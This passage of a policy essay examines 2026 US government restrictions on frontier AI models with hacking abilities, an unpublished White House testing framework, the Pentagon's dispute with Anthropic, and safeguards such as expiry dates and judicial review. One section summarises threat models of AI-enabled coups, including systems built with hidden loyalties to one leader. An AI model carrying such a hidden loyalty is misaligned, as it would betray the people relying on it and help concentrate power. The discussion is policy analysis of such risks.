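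Most of the defensive work in those weeks came from other measures, which could have gone ahead with Fable 5 running. CISA issued its patching directive on 10 June, and the executive order had given the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate repairs. The order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools.

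According to Bove, Anthropic promised in the negotiations to let the government test new models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. A common scale could help prevent the next dispute, but agreeing on one doesn't require a worldwide shutdown.

The order probably did little to slow attackers. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, attackers could have used that model instead, with no delay. If Sacks was right, the order delayed some attackers by at most 18 days, less than half the median time that organisations take to patch a flaw attackers are already exploiting. Maldonado would require the government to show, before it restricts a closed American model, that open or foreign models don't already have the capability. That rule is sensible and might have prevented the episode.

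### What became of the voluntary framework

The leading companies agreed to the framework at the White House on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, learned some of its contents from people familiar with the process. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but one of her sources said that it defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees would have only limited access to it.

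CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret in September. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. There seems to be no report of its publication since.

Whether "licensing" is the right word depends on what happens to a company that refuses to take part. The order gives officials no power to punish a refusal, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that national security scrutiny and reputational damage may make participation close to mandatory. After June, every developer knew that Commerce was willing to act against a model already on sale. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors don't like a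 product that officials might shut down. No developer seems to have openly refused, but that proves little, because a company that expects trouble for refusing will comply.

Because the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, nobody has to supervise the people who download them, which limits the expansion of government control for now. If officials later try to close that gap, they will face the growing enforcement problem that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. More immediately, some smaller developers worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government has approved them.

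### Capability in a few hands

Restricting access can also concentrate power even if the restriction never grows. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that in the past, anyone seizing power needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who could refuse. AI systems that did their work would weaken this check. A leader could deploy systems loyal only to himself, or somebody could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others rely on. A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

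Interim measures mainly affect exclusive access, because every month that a limit adds to the adaptation window is also a month in which a few officials and firms have an ability that everyone else lacks. Thirty days with a better hacking model is far too short for a coup, and under the June order, government access should be subject to restrictions on use and disclosure. The danger would be greater if the systems were much more capable, the delay were longer, and outsiders did not know who had access or what they did with it.

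*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions so that none has a monopoly. An interim measure could do this by adding courts, congressional staff and state governments to the banks and software companies that already qualify as trusted partners. More partners would mean more accounts that somebody could steal or misuse. But a court needs enough access to protect its own systems and understand what the executive can do, and that access doesn't have to include permission to build exploits.

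Officials can also use access as a reward. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the administration could use the government's role in choosing partners against companies it is in conflict with.

The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic is a real example of this concern. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models because it feared mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. The government then designated it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin found that the government had wanted "to make a public example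 out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model. AP expected the government to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in an appeals court.

The designation makes it harder to trust officials with nonproliferation measures, although it wasn't one itself. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so a grudge against Anthropic can't be the only reason for the restrictions.

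The dispute also shows why the number of companies with a capability matters. If only three have the best models, a government that wants help with mass surveillance has just three to ask, but it can put pressure on each. With 50, it would probably find a willing supplier sooner, but it would struggle to keep the technology from all its opponents. Wide access therefore gives citizens some protection against a government monopoly on AI, but not against government use of it.

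### Whether a catastrophe would bring harsher powers

Supporters of limits can reply that if a major attack finds society unprepared, frightened voters and legislators may accept far more control than any interim measure involves. Kapoor and Narayanan lend this some support when they note that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand FBI surveillance. More recently, Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

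The reply is right that doing nothing also puts liberty at risk, but it doesn't justify every limit. Let p be the chance of a major attack without a limit and q the chance with it. If H is the liberty that people would lose in the crackdown after an attack, and C what they lose through the limit itself, the limit protects liberty on balance only if

C < (p − q) × H

Suppose a limit lowers the chance of an attack from 10 to 8 percent. It passes the test only if it harms liberty less than a fiftieth as much as the crackdown after an attack would. Nobody knows the real figures, but a 30-day review might pass. The June shutdown would fail if Anthropic was right that other models had the same capability, because an attack would then be about as likely with the shutdown as without it.

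Better defences also lower the chance of a successful attack, usually while restricting liberty less, so the reply supports resilience at least as strongly. It may work best as an argument for writing emergency rules in advance. Officials improvised in June 2026 even though there had been no attack. They would have less excuse to improvise after one if Congress had already decided what they may do when a model proves dangerous, for how long and with what evidence.

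### Keeping a temporary measure temporary

A statute would address the third mark. Maldonado wants Congress to require written notice, a chance for the company to respond and correct the problem, fixed timelines and a right of appeal. She would also write the June executive order into law so that later administrations can't easily reverse it. Durability reassures developers, but it is risky in a law meant to permit temporary limits. It would be safer for Congress to permanently establish how officials must justify a limit, but have each limit lapse unless they justify it again.

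Congress's choice of which agency holds the power also matters. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI because the public can question it more easily than the national security agencies. A civilian agency might know less about hacking than the NSA, but it could ask the NSA to run tests and still make the decisions itself.

If thresholds were published, developers would know when a limit applies, and officials would find it harder to single out one company. De Mooy uses encryption as a precedent, because officials published the key lengths that triggered export controls but kept their assessment methods classified. An AI threshold could name an ability, such as building working browser exploits without expert help, while the exact test questions stayed secret. Publishing a threshold wouldn't guarantee that it was sensible.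 The 40-bit limit on encryption keys was public, and it kept products weak for years.

Export law already allows published controls with an end date. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could place models above certain technical parameters in a holding category for emerging technologies. An item leaves that category after a year unless officials extend the period or move it to a regular control list. This is closer to an interim measure than the June letter was. A year is still long, because open-weight models lag frontier models in hacking by only four to seven months, so Commerce should review such a listing whenever a comparable open model appears.

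Expiry dates often fail to end government powers when renewal is easy. The Patriot Act set 16 surveillance powers to expire in 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which did not lapse until 2020. This history is a good reason to make renewal of temporary AI controls depend on published evidence of defenders' progress. The June executive order caps each review at 30 days, but the order itself has no expiry date.

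Judicial review worked in the supply-chain case, but the ruling came about five months after Anthropic sued, which is as long as the whole window for browser exploits. A judge can suspend an order sooner, and Legion had signalled that it would ask for this. However, the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The June executive order also creates no rights enforceable in court. Congress could address these problems by giving affected companies and customers a fast hearing and, as far as the Constitution allows, letting the court decide whether a restriction was lawful even after the government has withdrawn it.

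Outside auditing has made some progress, though mostly for companies. On 3 December, signatories of the White House's AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes going further, with published hazard levels and independent examiners inside AI companies.

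Neither plan does much about officials who abuse their access. An auditor who checks whether Anthropic's safeguards work won't find out why the government removed a company from a list of trusted partners, or what an agency did with a model during its 30 days. Congress could have an inspector general investigate those questions, with access to the classified test results and the logs, and require a public count of the models officials had reviewed, delayed or restricted. Some of the details would have to stay secret, but the government could publish the dates of these actions.
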